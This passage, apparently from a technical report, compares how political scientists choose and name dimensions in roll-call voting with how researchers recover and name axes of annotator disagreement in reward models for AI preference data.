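| Log-likelihood | −12,965.14 | −11,844.19 |
| Parameters | 1,072 | 1,658 |
| Akaike information criterion (AIC) | 28,074 | 27,004 |
| Schwarz criterion | 30,867 | 31,324 |

The two-dimensional model correctly classifies only 400 more of the 47,739 votes than the one-dimensional model, and it has 55% more parameters. A likelihood-ratio test nevertheless rejects the one-dimensional model. Jackman's text gives 1,120.95 as twice the difference in log-likelihoods, but according to the table that is the difference itself, and twice that is 2,241.90. Both numbers are far above the critical value of 643.42, so the discrepancy doesn't change the test's result. Jackman warns, however, that the informative priors prevent the usual interpretation of this test.

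AIC favors two dimensions and the Schwarz criterion favors one because they penalize parameters differently. An extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 1 under AIC, and by at least half the logarithm of the number of observations under the Schwarz criterion. Jackman's figures imply 100 observations, one per senator, so the Schwarz threshold is 2.3. The second dimension raised the log-likelihood by 1.9 per added parameter, which is enough for AIC but not for the Schwarz criterion. If we counted each of the 47,739 votes as an observation, the Schwarz threshold would be 5.4 and the criterion would favor one dimension much more strongly. Aldrich and colleagues call the size of such penalties arbitrary.

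The second dimension matters more for some purposes than the classification rate suggests. Of the 40 roll calls that did not separate senators on the first dimension, 26 separated them on the second. A researcher who only wants to predict votes can omit the second dimension, but doing so would remove the division that matters most for studying trade policy.

### The dispute over Congress

In *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, Poole and Rosenthal (1990) fitted a version of NOMINATE to more than ten million votes from 1789 to 1985. One dimension classified about 80% of them correctly, and a second added about three percentage points. In the Senate, a third dimension added one more point but required 77,479 additional parameters. They concluded that Congress has about one and a half dimensions, meaning a dominant one and a weaker one that matters in some periods. In the House, the weaker dimension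 was most consistently important from 1939 to 1970, often on votes about civil rights, which divided northern and southern Democrats.

They also fitted up to 50 dimensions to each of three Houses. The 97th House (1981–1982) had at most two dimensions, and the second was very weak. The 85th (1957–1958) clearly had two. The 32nd (1851–1852), which met while the Whig party was collapsing, showed signs of four, but even with four the model classified only 78% of votes correctly.

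Koford (1989), in *Dimensions in Congressional Voting*, objected that a one-dimensional model fits the votes well even when voting is not one-dimensional. Suppose, for example, that members' positions are spread evenly over a disc, everyone votes without error, and each roll call divides the disc with a straight line through its center. A one-dimensional model can only divide the disc with a vertical line. If the true line is tilted by 30 degrees, the model misclassifies the members between the two lines, who make up 30/180 of the disc. If all directions are equally common, the tilt averages 45 degrees, so the model gets 75% of votes right even though it ignores one of two equally important dimensions.

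Under several assumptions, Koford found that one dimension would correctly classify 66–75% of votes that are not one-dimensional. After rescaling the published results to allow for this, Koford estimated the success of one dimension at only 25–50% and found the second and third dimensions important.

Poole and Rosenthal first tested each dimension by itself. On average across 99 Houses, the first dimension classified 84.3% of votes correctly and the second 70.8%, compared with 66.7% for guessing that every member voted with the majority. The first dimension therefore removes about 53% of the errors from that guess, and the second about 12%.

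Their other answer was to calculate how well one dimension should do if there were really two equal ones. With members spread evenly over a disc, and majorities of the sizes seen in Congress, the answer is 78.9% if nobody makes errors. This is close to the observed 80%, which seems to support Koford. But real members do make errors, since even the two-dimensional model classifies only 83.5% of votes correctly. One dimension would get 78.9% of those votes right, and by luck it would also get 21.1% of the remaining 16.5% right:

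0.835 × 0.789 + 0.165 × 0.211 = 0.694.

The observed 80% is well above 69.4%, so the two dimensions are not equally important. That is good evidence for a dominant dimension, but it does not show that the others are negligible. The calculation also assumes that members are spread evenly, but they belong to two parties.

In *On Dimensionalizing Roll Call Votes in the U.S. Congress* (Poole, Rosenthal and Koford 1991), Koford still maintained that much roll-call voting does not fit a single dimension. *What Can We Learn about Congressional Politics from Dimensional Studies of Roll-Call Voting?* (Koford 1994) added that the method fails when legislators care about some issues more than others, because they can then trade votes. This objection does not apply to preference data, because annotators choose alone and cannot trade votes.

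Heckman and Snyder also found more dimensions than Poole and Rosenthal, and concluded that features of particular issues influence votes in addition to ideology. Their estimate has too many dimensions for the median voter model, which predicts that the member in the middle gets his or her way. A middle generally exists only on a single dimension.

### How polarized parties hide other dimensions

Aldrich and colleagues tested whether scaling can recover a known number of dimensions. They simulated legislatures of 101 members in two parties, with between 1 and 20 policy dimensions. On one to four of these dimensions, the two parties' average positions differed by an amount set between 0 and 7. On the rest, the averages were equal. Within each party, positions had a standard deviation of 1 on every dimension and were uncorrelated across dimensions.

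Simulated members compared a randomly placed proposal with a randomly placed status quo, and voted for the nearer one with some error. To match the average number of roll calls in the Senates of 1945–2010, the researchers took 525 from each simulated legislature, counting only those on which more than 3% of members were in the minority. They ran 3,600 simulations, scaled the votes with W-NOMINATE, and compared the APREs with those of the real Senates.

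The method worked when the parties did not differ. The aggregate proportional reduction in error (APRE) of a one-dimensional model fell quickly as the true number of dimensions rose, and it matched the real Senate's APRE only when that number was between one and three.

When the parties were polarized, the simulated votes appeared to have one or two dimensions, whether the true number was one, four, seven or fifteen. As the separation between the parties, D, increased, the APRE of the one-dimensional model rose and the gains from adding a second, third or fourth dimension shrank toward zero. The simulations already resembled the real Senate at D = 3. This separation is not extreme, since the 86th Senate (1959–1961), perhaps the least polarized since the Second World War, had a separation of about 3 or 4.

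The variances explain the result. With fifteen dimensions and parties 4 apart on four of them, the two party averages are 8 apart. Members' positions along the line joining those averages have a variance of 17, of which 1 is within parties and 16 is between them. The variance is 1 in each of the fourteen directions at right angles to that line. The line therefore accounts for 17/31, or 55%, of all the variation, compared with 7% for any single direction when the parties don't differ. If the parties are 4 apart on only one dimension, the share is 26%. This lower share fits the exceptions in the simulations, where polarization on one dimension sometimes left the one-dimensional APRE well below the typical value.

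Scaling each party separately removes the variance between parties and leaves a variance of 1 in every direction, whatever D is. In the simulations, the APREs within parties hardly changed with D and indicated the true number of dimensions much better. When there were four dimensions and polarization was strong, the results slightly underestimated the number, suggesting three.

The researchers then scaled Senate Democrats and Republicans separately for 1945–2010. For the whole Senate, the evidence for a single dimension had grown much stronger over time. Within the parties there was no such trend, and if anything the number of dimensions had risen slightly. Separate scaling drops votes on which a party is nearly unanimous, but this does not explain the difference, because scaling the whole Senate without those votes gave nearly the same results. This suggests that the parties moved apart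 while the number of issues dividing senators stayed about the same.

The evidence for many dimensions within parties is weaker than the evidence that polarization can hide them. If votes were random apart from the effect of party, each party's votes would also look high-dimensional, because a small number of dimensions cannot explain noise. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely because legislators' positions within their parties are stable over time. They also assume that votes dividing a party come to the floor at random, but party leaders may keep such votes from happening.

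### Bills, issues and domains

The number of dimensions also depends on which votes are analyzed together. In *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered*, Roberts, Smith and Haptonstahl (2016) scaled votes from 1955 to 2008 separately by bill and by policy area. Most major bills needed more than one dimension. Combining votes into larger sets reduced the number of dimensions and made the liberal–conservative one more dominant.

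A second dimension can explain votes on a few bills yet barely improve the fit for a whole Congress, because party divides members on nearly every bill, while other divisions are specific to a few. Suppose a farm bill has 10 roll calls, and a second dimension lowers the error rate on them from 20% to 10%. In a Congress with 1,000 roll calls, this lowers the overall error rate by only 0.1 percentage points, so an analyst looking at the whole Congress would discard the dimension.

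Poole and Rosenthal got a different result when they tested by issue. They divided the 1,540 roll calls of the 95th House (1977–1978) into four groups, scaled each separately, and compared the distances between members. The correlations were around 0.9 among three of the groups, which covered government management, social welfare and a mixture of other topics. Correlations between those three and the fourth group, foreign and defense policy, were between 0.7 and 0.8. Each group had at least 229 votes, far more than a typical bill. With only a few votes, a second dimension can easily fit noise, so some of the apparent complexity in single bills may not be real.

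In *Multiple Ideal Points*, Moser, Rodríguez and Lofland (2021) keep one dimension but let each legislator have different positions on it in different domains, such as defense and agriculture. Their model uses all the votes together, rather than analyzing each domain separately, and estimates which legislators have the same position in every domain. These "stayers" put the domains on a common scale, since a position on defense can be compared with one on agriculture only if some legislators have the same position on both.

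They applied the model to 17 issue areas in the Houses of 1981–2016. The share of stayers was low in the 1980s and rose from the early 1990s, but dropped sharply in the 112th House (2011–2012), after many Tea Party Republicans won seats. Even in the 111th House, which had the fewest members who moved between domains, 100 members, nearly a quarter of those analyzed, were more likely than not to have at least two positions.

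Giving a legislator several positions differs from adding a dimension. A second dimension gives every legislator another coordinate, including those who do not need one, whereas this model adds positions only for legislators whose votes require them. The two measures can also move separately, as they did during Barack Obama's presidency, when the first W-NOMINATE dimension explained a consistently high share of the variation while the share of stayers varied widely.

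Annotators may also want different things in different domains, such as brevity in answers about code but not in replies about grief. A low-rank reward model can represent this with two basis rewards because its embeddings include the prompt. Tastes that vary by domain can therefore increase the number of dimensions. Estimating a separate position for each domain would take much more data than most annotators provide. The median annotator in the study by Eldagla and colleagues made about 75 decisions, or between four and five per domain if spread evenly over 17 domains.

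The number of dimensions depends on the votes, the grouping and the measure, so it makes little sense to look for one true number. Andrew Gelman argues in *Ideal point models* that the number is a modeling choice, not really a parameter to estimate. He treats one dimension as a starting point and expects additional dimensions to explain more of the data. Some methods do estimate the number, including the sparse factor analysis in *Estimating Spatial Preferences from Votes and Text*, which combines legislators' votes with their words. Such an estimate is useful, but it depends on how the method balances fit against complexity. A researcher can defend a choice of two dimensions by showing what the second adds and that a third would add little.

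### How agreement about quality hides disagreement about values

In preference data, quality can hide other dimensions much as party does in Congress. In both cases, one strong influence determines most of the choices and leaves few errors that adding dimensions could remove. The difference is that party divides legislators, while annotators mostly agree that a correct and readable reply is better than a confused one.

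Suppose annotators belong to two equally large groups, A and B. When they compare a religious reply with a secular one, their values add 1 to the log-odds of choosing the religious reply in group A and subtract 1 in group B. The religious reply may also be better written, which adds the same amount to the log-odds for everyone. The table shows how much a model improves when it includes the annotator's group.

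| Shared lead of the religious reply (log-odds) | Group A chooses it | Group B chooses it | Gain in accuracy | Reduction in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 23 points | 0.11 |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 0 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 0 | 0.02 |

The groups' values are equally far apart in every row. With a shared lead of 1, knowing the group no longer improves accuracy, because the religious reply is the best guess for everyone. Log loss still shows a clear difference, but with a lead of 3 that difference nearly disappears too, and a researcher would need many more choices to detect it.

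A researcher can look for dimensions only among pairs whose two options are similar in quality, which is the counterpart of scaling each party separately. The researcher fits the shared reward to one part of the data, uses it to select pairs from another part for which it predicts a split between, say, 40% and 60%, and fits the personal model to those pairs. Choosing pairs by how people actually voted would be a mistake, because some pairs split evenly by chance.

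Quality probably does not obscure other influences on choices much in Community Alignment. A shared reward that predicts only 67% of choices correctly does not predict most of them with high confidence, so other influences can still be detected.

Preference data may also contain groups that resemble political parties. If annotators in two countries differ on religion, formality and directness, the main axis of disagreement will separate the countries. A developer could then mistake three values for one. Fitting the model separately within each country would show whether the three values are still correlated among people from the same country.

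### What happens as the number of basis rewards grows

Eldagla and colleagues fitted RBD, their method that combines a shared reward with individual departures from it, to Community Alignment with 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20 basis rewards. RBD was about three percentage points more accurate than the pretrained reward model every time, so adding basis rewards did not improve accuracy. With one basis reward, annotators can differ only in the strength and sign of the same reward direction. In roll-call terms, the best choice for these data is close to a model with no dimensions, which agrees with the finding that individual departures did not improve predictions.

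LoRe overfits these data, and it got worse as its number of basis rewards grew. It was 0.4 points less accurate than the pretrained model with one basis reward, and 3.2 points less accurate on average with five or more. A developer who looked only at training accuracy would have mistaken this overfitting for evidence of many value dimensions.

On the artificial data with sixty simulated annotators, RBD predicted 89.0% of choices correctly with one basis reward, and its accuracy leveled off by four. But the researchers had built the annotators' tastes from ten concepts, so the number of basis rewards at which accuracy levels off is not the number of concepts that people care about. Koford's objection also applies here, because a single signed dimension was enough to reach 89% even though the choices depended on ten concepts.

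Part of the explanation is that the ten concepts overlap. Eldagla and colleagues measured such overlap with the effective rank, which counts directions according to how much each contributes. To calculate it, divide each singular value of the matrix of concept directions by their sum, so that they become shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The effective rank is then

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four equal shares of the variation give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 2.6, because most of the variation lies in one direction.

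The researchers' library of eleven named concepts, such as helpfulness, confidence and formatting, had an effective rank of only 3.48. Five concepts related to quality had an effective rank of 1.54, so they covered about one and a half distinct directions. The researchers replaced most of this cluster with concepts about style, which gave them twelve concepts with an effective rank of 5.19. They built the simulated annotators from the ten most independent concepts.

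A list of eleven value names can thus correspond to between three and four distinct directions in an embedding. This limits how many separately named axes a developer can tell apart with that library. The calculation does not show how many dimensions people disagree on, because it uses no data on their choices. People may disagree about only one of those directions, or about something that none of the eleven names covers.

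### A procedure for choosing the number

1. **Start with no dimensions of disagreement.** Fit the shared population reward, tune it carefully, and record its accuracy and log loss on held-out prompts.
2. **Add one basis reward at a time.** Continue until the held-out log loss has stopped improving for several steps. Tune the penalties again each time, unless they apply to the annotators' reward directions, as in RBD, and so do not depend on the number of basis rewards. If one basis reward has the same weight for everybody, leave it out of the count.
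3. **Find out how much improvement to expect from noise.** For the first dimension of disagreement, shuffle the annotator IDs, as in the test of individual weights. Shuffling removes every individual difference, so it is the wrong comparison for later dimensions. To test a third dimension, generate artificial choices from the fitted two-dimensional model, then fit models with two and three dimensions to them. Keep the third dimension only if it improves predictions of the real choices more than it does in at least 95 of 100 artificial datasets.
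4. **Repeat the analysis within groups.** Fit annotators from each country or language separately, and fit pairs of similar quality separately. If more dimensions pass the test there than in the full data, report both numbers. Groups with few choices need their own noise baseline, since extra dimensions fit small datasets more easily.
5. **Check that the subspace is stable.** Fit the model to two random halves of the annotators. For each half, predict how its annotators depart from the shared reward on the same few hundred held-out comparisons, and take the main principal components of those predictions. Put the components from each half in the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, scaled to length one. The singular values of Q₁'Q₂ measure how far the two subspaces overlap, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for shared ones. If they are 0.95, 0.88 and 0.21, and shuffled data produce values up to 0.35,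 only two dimensions are stable. The individual axes may still differ between the halves, because this comparison ignores rotation.
6. **Try the procedure on data with a known answer.** Simulate annotators with one, two, four and eight value dimensions, under the same realistic conditions as the planted signals in the test of individual weights. If the procedure finds two dimensions when there are really four, then two is a lower limit for the real data.
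7. **Choose the smallest number that passes, and report what the next dimension would have changed.** List the comparisons whose predictions improve most when it is added. If they all concern one topic, a developer who cares about that topic may have good reason to include it, even when overall accuracy barely moves.

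## Working out what a recovered axis means

After a researcher fits a model and chooses the number of dimensions, each axis is still only a column of numbers. A name such as "secular versus religious" adds a claim about why people at one end choose differently from people at the other. The claim can be wrong even when the model predicts well, because the predictions don't depend on the name.

### How roll-call scholars name an axis

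Political scientists usually begin by reading the votes with large discriminations on the axis and looking for a subject they share. Jackman found the trade axis in the 105th Senate this way. Poole and Rosenthal needed a more mechanical rule for two centuries of roll calls. For each vote, they compared the share of errors that one dimension removes with the share that two dimensions remove. They named the second dimension after the topics whose votes most often gained at least 0.2, as when the share rises from 0.50 to 0.75. *Ideal Points and American Political Development* (Bateman and Lapinski, 2016) describes this rule.

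The rule identifies topics but can't explain why they divide people. Outside information helps explain this. Poole and Rosenthal (1994), in *Congress and Railroad Regulation*, found that in the 1880s, representatives from big cities were mostly at one end of the second dimension and those from farm states at the other. The model was given no information about anyone's district, so this pattern supports the name "urban–rural".

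A good name for an axis should also fit votes that did not help to produce the axis. Poole and Rosenthal report that leaving out all the railroad votes would hardly change members' positions, so those votes are a fair test of the map. In January 1885, the House voted on whether to strike out a ban on railroads charging more for a short haul than for a longer one on the same route. A straight line across the two-dimensional map misclassified only 28 representatives, though this slightly overstates the map's accuracy because the researchers chose the line to fit that vote. The earliest railroad votes, from the 1870s, did not fit the map's usual divisions, so a name that works for a topic in one decade may fail in another.

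### Names that expire

Poole and Rosenthal say that the second dimension reflected race before the Civil War, urban–rural differences from then until the Great Depression, and race again afterward. Bateman and Lapinski give a less tidy account, based on the content that Poole and Rosenthal later listed in a book. In it, the dimension concerned the currency from 1865 to 1896 and had no consistent content from about 1900 to the 1940s. Civil rights then met the threshold in most Senates from 1949 on, but in only one House (1965–1967). "Currency" and "urban–rural" may describe the same division, since many farm-state members wanted silver money. Even so, members' second coordinates in 1890 and 1960 reflect positions on different questions.

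The first dimension has the same problem in a milder form. Southern Democrats were at its left end in the 1880s. Poole and Rosenthal attribute this to a conflict over redistribution between the poor South and the richer North and West, at a time when the South was disfranchising African Americans. A reader who reads "left" in its modern sense would guess wrong about these members' views on civil rights. Bateman and Lapinski call the liberal–conservative label "highly anachronistic and misleading" for some periods. They also cite opposition to freer trade, which was a conservative position in the 1950s and a liberal one by the 1980s.

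Names for preference axes can become outdated faster than names for roll-call axes, because every few months developers replace the models that write the responses. If one year's religious replies are long and warm and the next year's are short and dry, an axis that separates the same annotators in both years may depend on different features of the text. A developer who refits the scaling model should therefore reread the highly discriminating comparisons before reusing a name.

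### Ideology or party

Most scholars call the first dimension of congressional voting "ideology." Poole and Rosenthal use the word to mean that one can predict a member's positions on some issues from their positions on others. Bateman and Lapinski object that this definition describes a pattern in votes but not its content. Members could vote in consistent blocs for many reasons, and whether a bloc is liberal depends on what it supports. The second dimension also counts as ideology under Poole and Rosenthal's definition. Other scholars have read the first dimension as partisanship and the second as ideology.

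In *Beyond Ideology* (2009), Frances Lee disputed the ideological reading, arguing that senators also act as members of competing teams. The parties split on many questions with no clear ideological content, and they split more when the president takes a side.

Party alone doesn't explain the 1885 railroad vote. Predicting that every representative would vote with their party would have produced 24 more errors than the map did. But the map's better fit doesn't establish that ideology caused the votes. Poole and Rosenthal suggest that voting blocs could be stable even without conviction, because constituents who can't judge a complicated bill can still see whether their representative voted with the usual allies. Daniel Ho and Kevin Quinn give a similar warning about judges in *How Not to Lie with Judicial Votes* (2010). Scores estimated from votes summarize who agrees with whom, but they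 don't by themselves show that ideology produced the agreement.

To decide between two interpretations of a dimension, a researcher needs votes on which the interpretations predict different results. If the first dimension measures ideology, senators should vote the same way on similar bills whichever party holds the White House. If it measures teamwork within parties, many should switch sides when the presidency changes hands. On most roll calls, the liberal position is also the Democratic position, so those votes can't distinguish the two interpretations.

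### Government against opposition

Giving the recovered axis the wrong name makes a map of the British House of Commons obviously wrong. In *Identifying Intra-Party Voting Blocs in the UK House of Commons*, Spirling and Quinn (2009) scaled the votes of Labour and Conservative members from 1997 to 2001, under Tony Blair's Labour government. The table shows where NOMINATE placed five well-known members.

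| Member | Known position | NOMINATE score |
|---|---|---|
| Giles Radice | Labour modernizer, loyal to Blair | −0.90 |
| John Prescott | Labour deputy leader | −0.85 |
| Dennis Skinner | Left-wing Labour rebel | −0.60 |
| Jeremy Corbyn | Left-wing Labour rebel | −0.56 |
| William Hague | Conservative leader | 0.90 |

If the axis ran from left to right, Corbyn would be slightly closer to the Conservatives than Blair's loyalists were. Two other scaling methods gave the same order. This happened because the Conservatives voted against nearly everything the government proposed, so Labour rebels were voting with them. As with the Squad in Congress, the voting record doesn't show that the two sides voted No for opposite reasons. Rotating or stretching the map doesn't solve this problem.

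The axis measures support for the government, and the scores make sense when read that way. Spirling and McLean (2006), in *UK OC OK?*, traced misleading rankings from another of Poole's programs to the same cause. Checking the name "left–right" against outside data could easily miss the mistake, because across the whole chamber Labour members are to the left of Conservatives on both the map and any sensible survey. The name is wrong only within the Labour Party, so researchers should also check names within groups.

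In *Government-Opposition or Left-Right?*, Hix and Noury (2016) scaled votes from 16 legislatures, then tested how far each party's votes were explained by its left–right position and by whether it was in government or opposition. Being in government or opposition mattered more in most types of system, so Britain is more typical than the United States. Left–right coalitions formed issue by issue mainly in presidential systems with coalition governments and in parliamentary systems with minority governments. In the Czech Republic, the structure of voting changed significantly when a majority government replaced a minority one. Hix and Noury therefore call the scores "revealed positions" rather than "ideal points".

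Annotators' setting can affect their choices, much as supporting a government can affect legislators' votes. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Reddit users reward jokes, while raters in Anthropic's HH dataset mark them down. A model fitted to both groups could produce an axis with forum users at one end and chatbot raters at the other. "Humor" would be a poor name for that axis if the same people like jokes on a forum and dislike them in a chatbot.

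### Principal components of chosen-minus-rejected differences

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, propose a quick way to get named axes from preference data. They took 550,000 comparisons, some labeled by people and some by GPT models, and embedded every response with a fixed model. For each comparison, they subtracted the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's, then applied principal component analysis to these differences. Each component is a direction in the embedding space, so it can score responses like any other reward. They call the result Decomposed Reward Models (DRMs) and report components that capture attributes such as humor and safety.

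Potthoff's principal components for roll calls describe how legislators differ on the same votes. DRMs use no annotator identities, so their components can't describe how people differ. A short derivation shows that these components don't mainly describe what people prefer either.

Let d be the embedding of the first response in a pair minus that of the second, in whatever order the file stores them. Let s be 1 if the annotator chose the first response and −1 if the annotator chose the second. The chosen-minus-rejected difference is then z = sd, and

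zz' = s²dd' = dd',

because s² is 1 either way. Flipping the preference label changes the sign of z but leaves zz' the same. Principal component analysis takes the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which is

(average of zz') − mm', where m is the average of z.

The first term is the same for every set of labels, so the labels affect the components only because the analysis centers the data by subtracting the mean m, which depends on the labels.

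Suppose the replies in every pair differ by 3 in length and by 1 in secularity, and the longer reply is equally likely to be the secular or the religious one. Annotators choose only by secularity.

| Share choosing the secular reply | Variance along length | Variance along secularity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 1 |
| 80% | 9 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 9 | 0 |

Length is the first component in every row, although nobody cares about it. The labels affect the second component, but in the wrong direction, because it shrinks as annotators agree more strongly on secular replies.

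Luo and colleagues motivate the method with an approximation in which the best reward direction w is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix Σ, though they stress that the link is not exact. The approximation replaces 1 − F(w'z), where F is the logistic function, with 1/2 + c(w'z), and leaves the constant c unspecified. Its value is −1/4. For centered differences, the condition for the best w then becomes

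−Σw/4 = 2λw,

where λ is a positive penalty on the length of w. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is w = 0. A linear reward fitted to centered differences learns nothing, because centering has removed the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. If w must have length 1, the same approximation favors the component with the smallest variance, not the largest.

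Preference information can still reach the components through the embeddings. Two of the three models Luo and colleagues used had already been trained as reward models, which makes a model's internal representation vary with the qualities that raters reward. This probably explains why the first component had the best overall accuracy in both models. But that information comes mostly from the earlier training, and hardly at all from the labels in the 550,000 comparisons.

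### Naming by the best of 100

To find out what the components meant, Luo and colleagues scored the top 100 on test sets for particular attributes and reported the best component for each. With the smaller reward model as the base, component 9 picked the funnier reply 96% of the time, compared with 69% for an ordinary reward with a single score.

The test sets for the finer attributes had only about 80 to 90 pairs each, so the best of 100 random guessers would get about 64% right. Luck can't explain a score of 96%, but the component may track something other than humor, since funny replies are probably also more informal and have more exclamation marks. Component 9 also tied for the best score on user-friendliness, and component 12 was best at both storytelling and linguistic creativity. The name "safety" has weaker support. The best components on that test got 74.5% right, slightly less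 than the ordinary reward's 75.9%, and one of them was the first component, which was also the best overall.

We would learn more from the best of 100 random directions on each attribute. Luo and colleagues ran a related comparison. They combined 100 components into one reward, giving more weight to those that did well on five labeled examples of the attribute, and did the same with 100 random directions. The table gives the average accuracy over five attributes, in percent. Where they tried two kinds of random direction, it shows the result for the better kind.

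| Base model | Ordinary reward | Random directions | DRM components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model | 71.4 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3-8B reward model | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 74.6 | 63.0 | 79.6 |

The components beat random directions every time, so they are a useful basis. But on the first model, random directions achieved 72% of the components' improvement over the ordinary reward. Most of that gain must come from weighting many directions using a few labeled examples, which can work even if no single direction means anything. Random directions did much worse on the third model, which isn't a reward model. This fits the view that reward-model embeddings already contain preference information, although the models differ in other ways too.

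Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the components one by one. A simple check is to flip each preference label at random, repeat the analysis and see whether the names change. By the derivation above, the components should change little unless the mean difference is large. Eldagla and colleagues ran this check on RBD. The shared direction fitted to flipped labels was unrelated to the real one, predicted choices at chance and matched no named concept, so RBD's direction depends on what people chose.

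### Matching an axis to a concept vector

Eldagla and colleagues tried to name the population direction by comparing it with directions whose meaning they had chosen. Their library had a vector for each of eleven concepts, computed as the average embedding difference between replies written to contrast on that concept. They measured the cosine between each vector and the population direction for 941 Community Alignment annotators.

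Seven of the eleven concepts matched the population direction better than random directions did, but their cosines with it were only 0.04 to 0.08 in absolute value. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 95% of random directions have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03 with any given vector. The best match, confidence, accounts for 0.6% of the population direction's squared length.

The match also depends on which model writes the text, as the sign of an axis can. A second model also wrote text for six of the concepts, and its vectors had an average cosine of 0.667 with the first model's.

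| Concept | Cosine with population direction | Cosine between the two models' vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.077 | 0.76 |
| Fluency | 0.062 | 0.78 |
| Diversity | 0.060 | 0.83 |
| Formatting | 0.053 | 0.93 |
| Repetition | −0.041 | −0.25 |
| Creativity | −0.022 | 0.95 |

The two models' vectors disagree enough to change the conclusions. Suppose an axis has a cosine of 0.06 with the first model's vector for a concept, and the two models' vectors for that concept have a cosine of 0.667 with each other. If the axis is unrelated to whatever distinguishes the two vectors, its cosine with the second will probably be between 0.02 and 0.06, so the concept may or may not pass the test. Diversity failed with the second model's vectors. For repetition, even the sign of the match is unreliable.

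Cosines can also understate how closely two directions are related, because responses hardly differ along many of the embedding's dimensions. The population direction has a cosine of 0.05 with the scoring direction of the pretrained reward model, but on Community Alignment the scores from the two directions correlate at 0.75. A better test of whether the name "confidence" fits the axis would be to score several hundred real pairs with both the axis and the concept vector, and correlate the scores.

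The population direction is what annotators share, so a name for it would describe the quality they agree on. To name a dimension of disagreement, we would need to use how individual annotators depart from that direction, but those departures did not predict choices in these data. Eldagla and colleagues ruled out length as a name for the shared reward because choosing the reply with more words matched only 50.8% of people's choices.

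### Descriptions learned from the data

A fixed list of concepts can't include a division that nobody thought of. Movva and colleagues instead start from the responses, using a method called WIMHF:

1. They train a sparse autoencoder on the embedding differences between the two responses in each pair. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active features. Theirs learns 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair.
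2. A language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses.
3. A second model sees only the description and judges, for 300 other pairs, which response fits it better. The researchers keep the description if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature's values.
4. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature affects people's choices, holding the difference in length fixed.

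The first three steps use no preference labels, so they show which preferences a dataset could measure, while only the fourth shows which preferences people expressed. DRMs do not clearly separate the two. In PRISM, responses differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, they differed more in content, such as whether they discussed social justice or gave concrete suggestions.

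Testing a description on new pairs is better than naming a feature after its most extreme examples, but the test is easy to pass. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 tests, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, and a description that just passes accounts for only 3% of the variation in its feature. Better evidence comes from the reasons that annotators wrote for some of their choices in Community Alignment. With a language model as the judge, 60% of the reasons matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

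Even an accurate description can suggest the wrong value. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. Movva and colleagues read the comparisons and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt, so annotators were apparently rejecting off-topic replies. Opposition to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left.

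*Inverse Constitutional AI* compresses a dataset into a short list of written principles, then tests how well a language model can reconstruct the original choices from them. This tests the list as a whole, so a wrong principle can go unnoticed among good ones. The model may also guess many choices correctly without any principles, so its accuracy without them should be the baseline.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, name the dimensions first. A language model lists reasons for choosing each option, groups the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions and scores the options on each. The researchers then find the embedding direction that best predicts each set of scores. In an experiment with 20 choices per person, a model restricted to ten named dimensions predicted people's choices better than one restricted to ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for moral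 dilemmas and 6.8 for films. It did at least as well as one restricted to ten principal components. Using the named dimensions as a set therefore did not reduce accuracy, but the experiment did not test them individually or cover chatbot responses.

The same work shows why people's approval is weak evidence that an axis has been named correctly. Some participants in the film experiment could confirm or delete the model's statements about their tastes. They clearly preferred the summaries based on this feedback, but using it did not improve predictions of their choices (the change was −0.7 points, well within the noise).

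### A value, a taste or a habit

Suppose one axis separates annotators who choose replies with a firm opinion on a controversial subject from those who choose replies that present several views. This axis has at least three possible interpretations.

| Reading | Why the groups choose differently | What should remove the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Value | One group thinks chatbots should not take sides | Replies that take the same side, or none |
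| Taste in style | One group dislikes an emphatic tone | Writing both replies in the same tone |
| Habit of judging | One group skims, and a firm answer is quicker to judge | Time and a reason to read both replies carefully |

If firm opinions always come with an emphatic tone in the original comparisons, those comparisons can't show which of the two the axis reflects. A concept vector can't show this either, because a language model asked to write opinionated replies will probably make them emphatic too.

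Movva and colleagues estimated how much the effect of each feature varied between annotators in Community Alignment. The preference between paragraphs and bulleted lists varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.42, nearly twice that of the next feature. Most annotators favored lists, but an estimated 18% favored paragraphs. A researcher looking for value dimensions may therefore find that the strongest axis is about formatting.

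Habits are harder to detect, because the annotator may not be aware of them. Raters in HH marked down replies that expressed uncertainty or asked a clarifying question. They may value directness, or they may have found a complete answer easier to reward than a question. Randomized order, response times and repeated questions help separate these explanations. A developer would normally want a chatbot to respect annotators' values and tastes, but would want to correct for habits that annotators would disown.

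### A protocol for testing a name

1. **Write down the name and its strongest rival before testing.** State what each predicts about comparisons that nobody has judged yet. For an axis that seems to be about religion, the rival might be length or warmth.
2. **Let independent labelers judge the name.** Show them held-out pairs without the axis scores, and ask which reply is more secular. Then ask the same about the rival, with the same labelers and the same number of pairs. Use people as well as language models, because models may share a mistaken idea of the concept.
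3. **Compare the two names while holding the other fixed.** Suppose the axis scores correlate at 0.50 with secularity and at 0.60 with length, and secularity and length correlate at 0.80. With length held fixed, the correlation with secularity is (0.50 − 0.60 × 0.80) / √((1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.80²)) = 0.04. The name "secular" has almost no support, despite the respectable 0.50.
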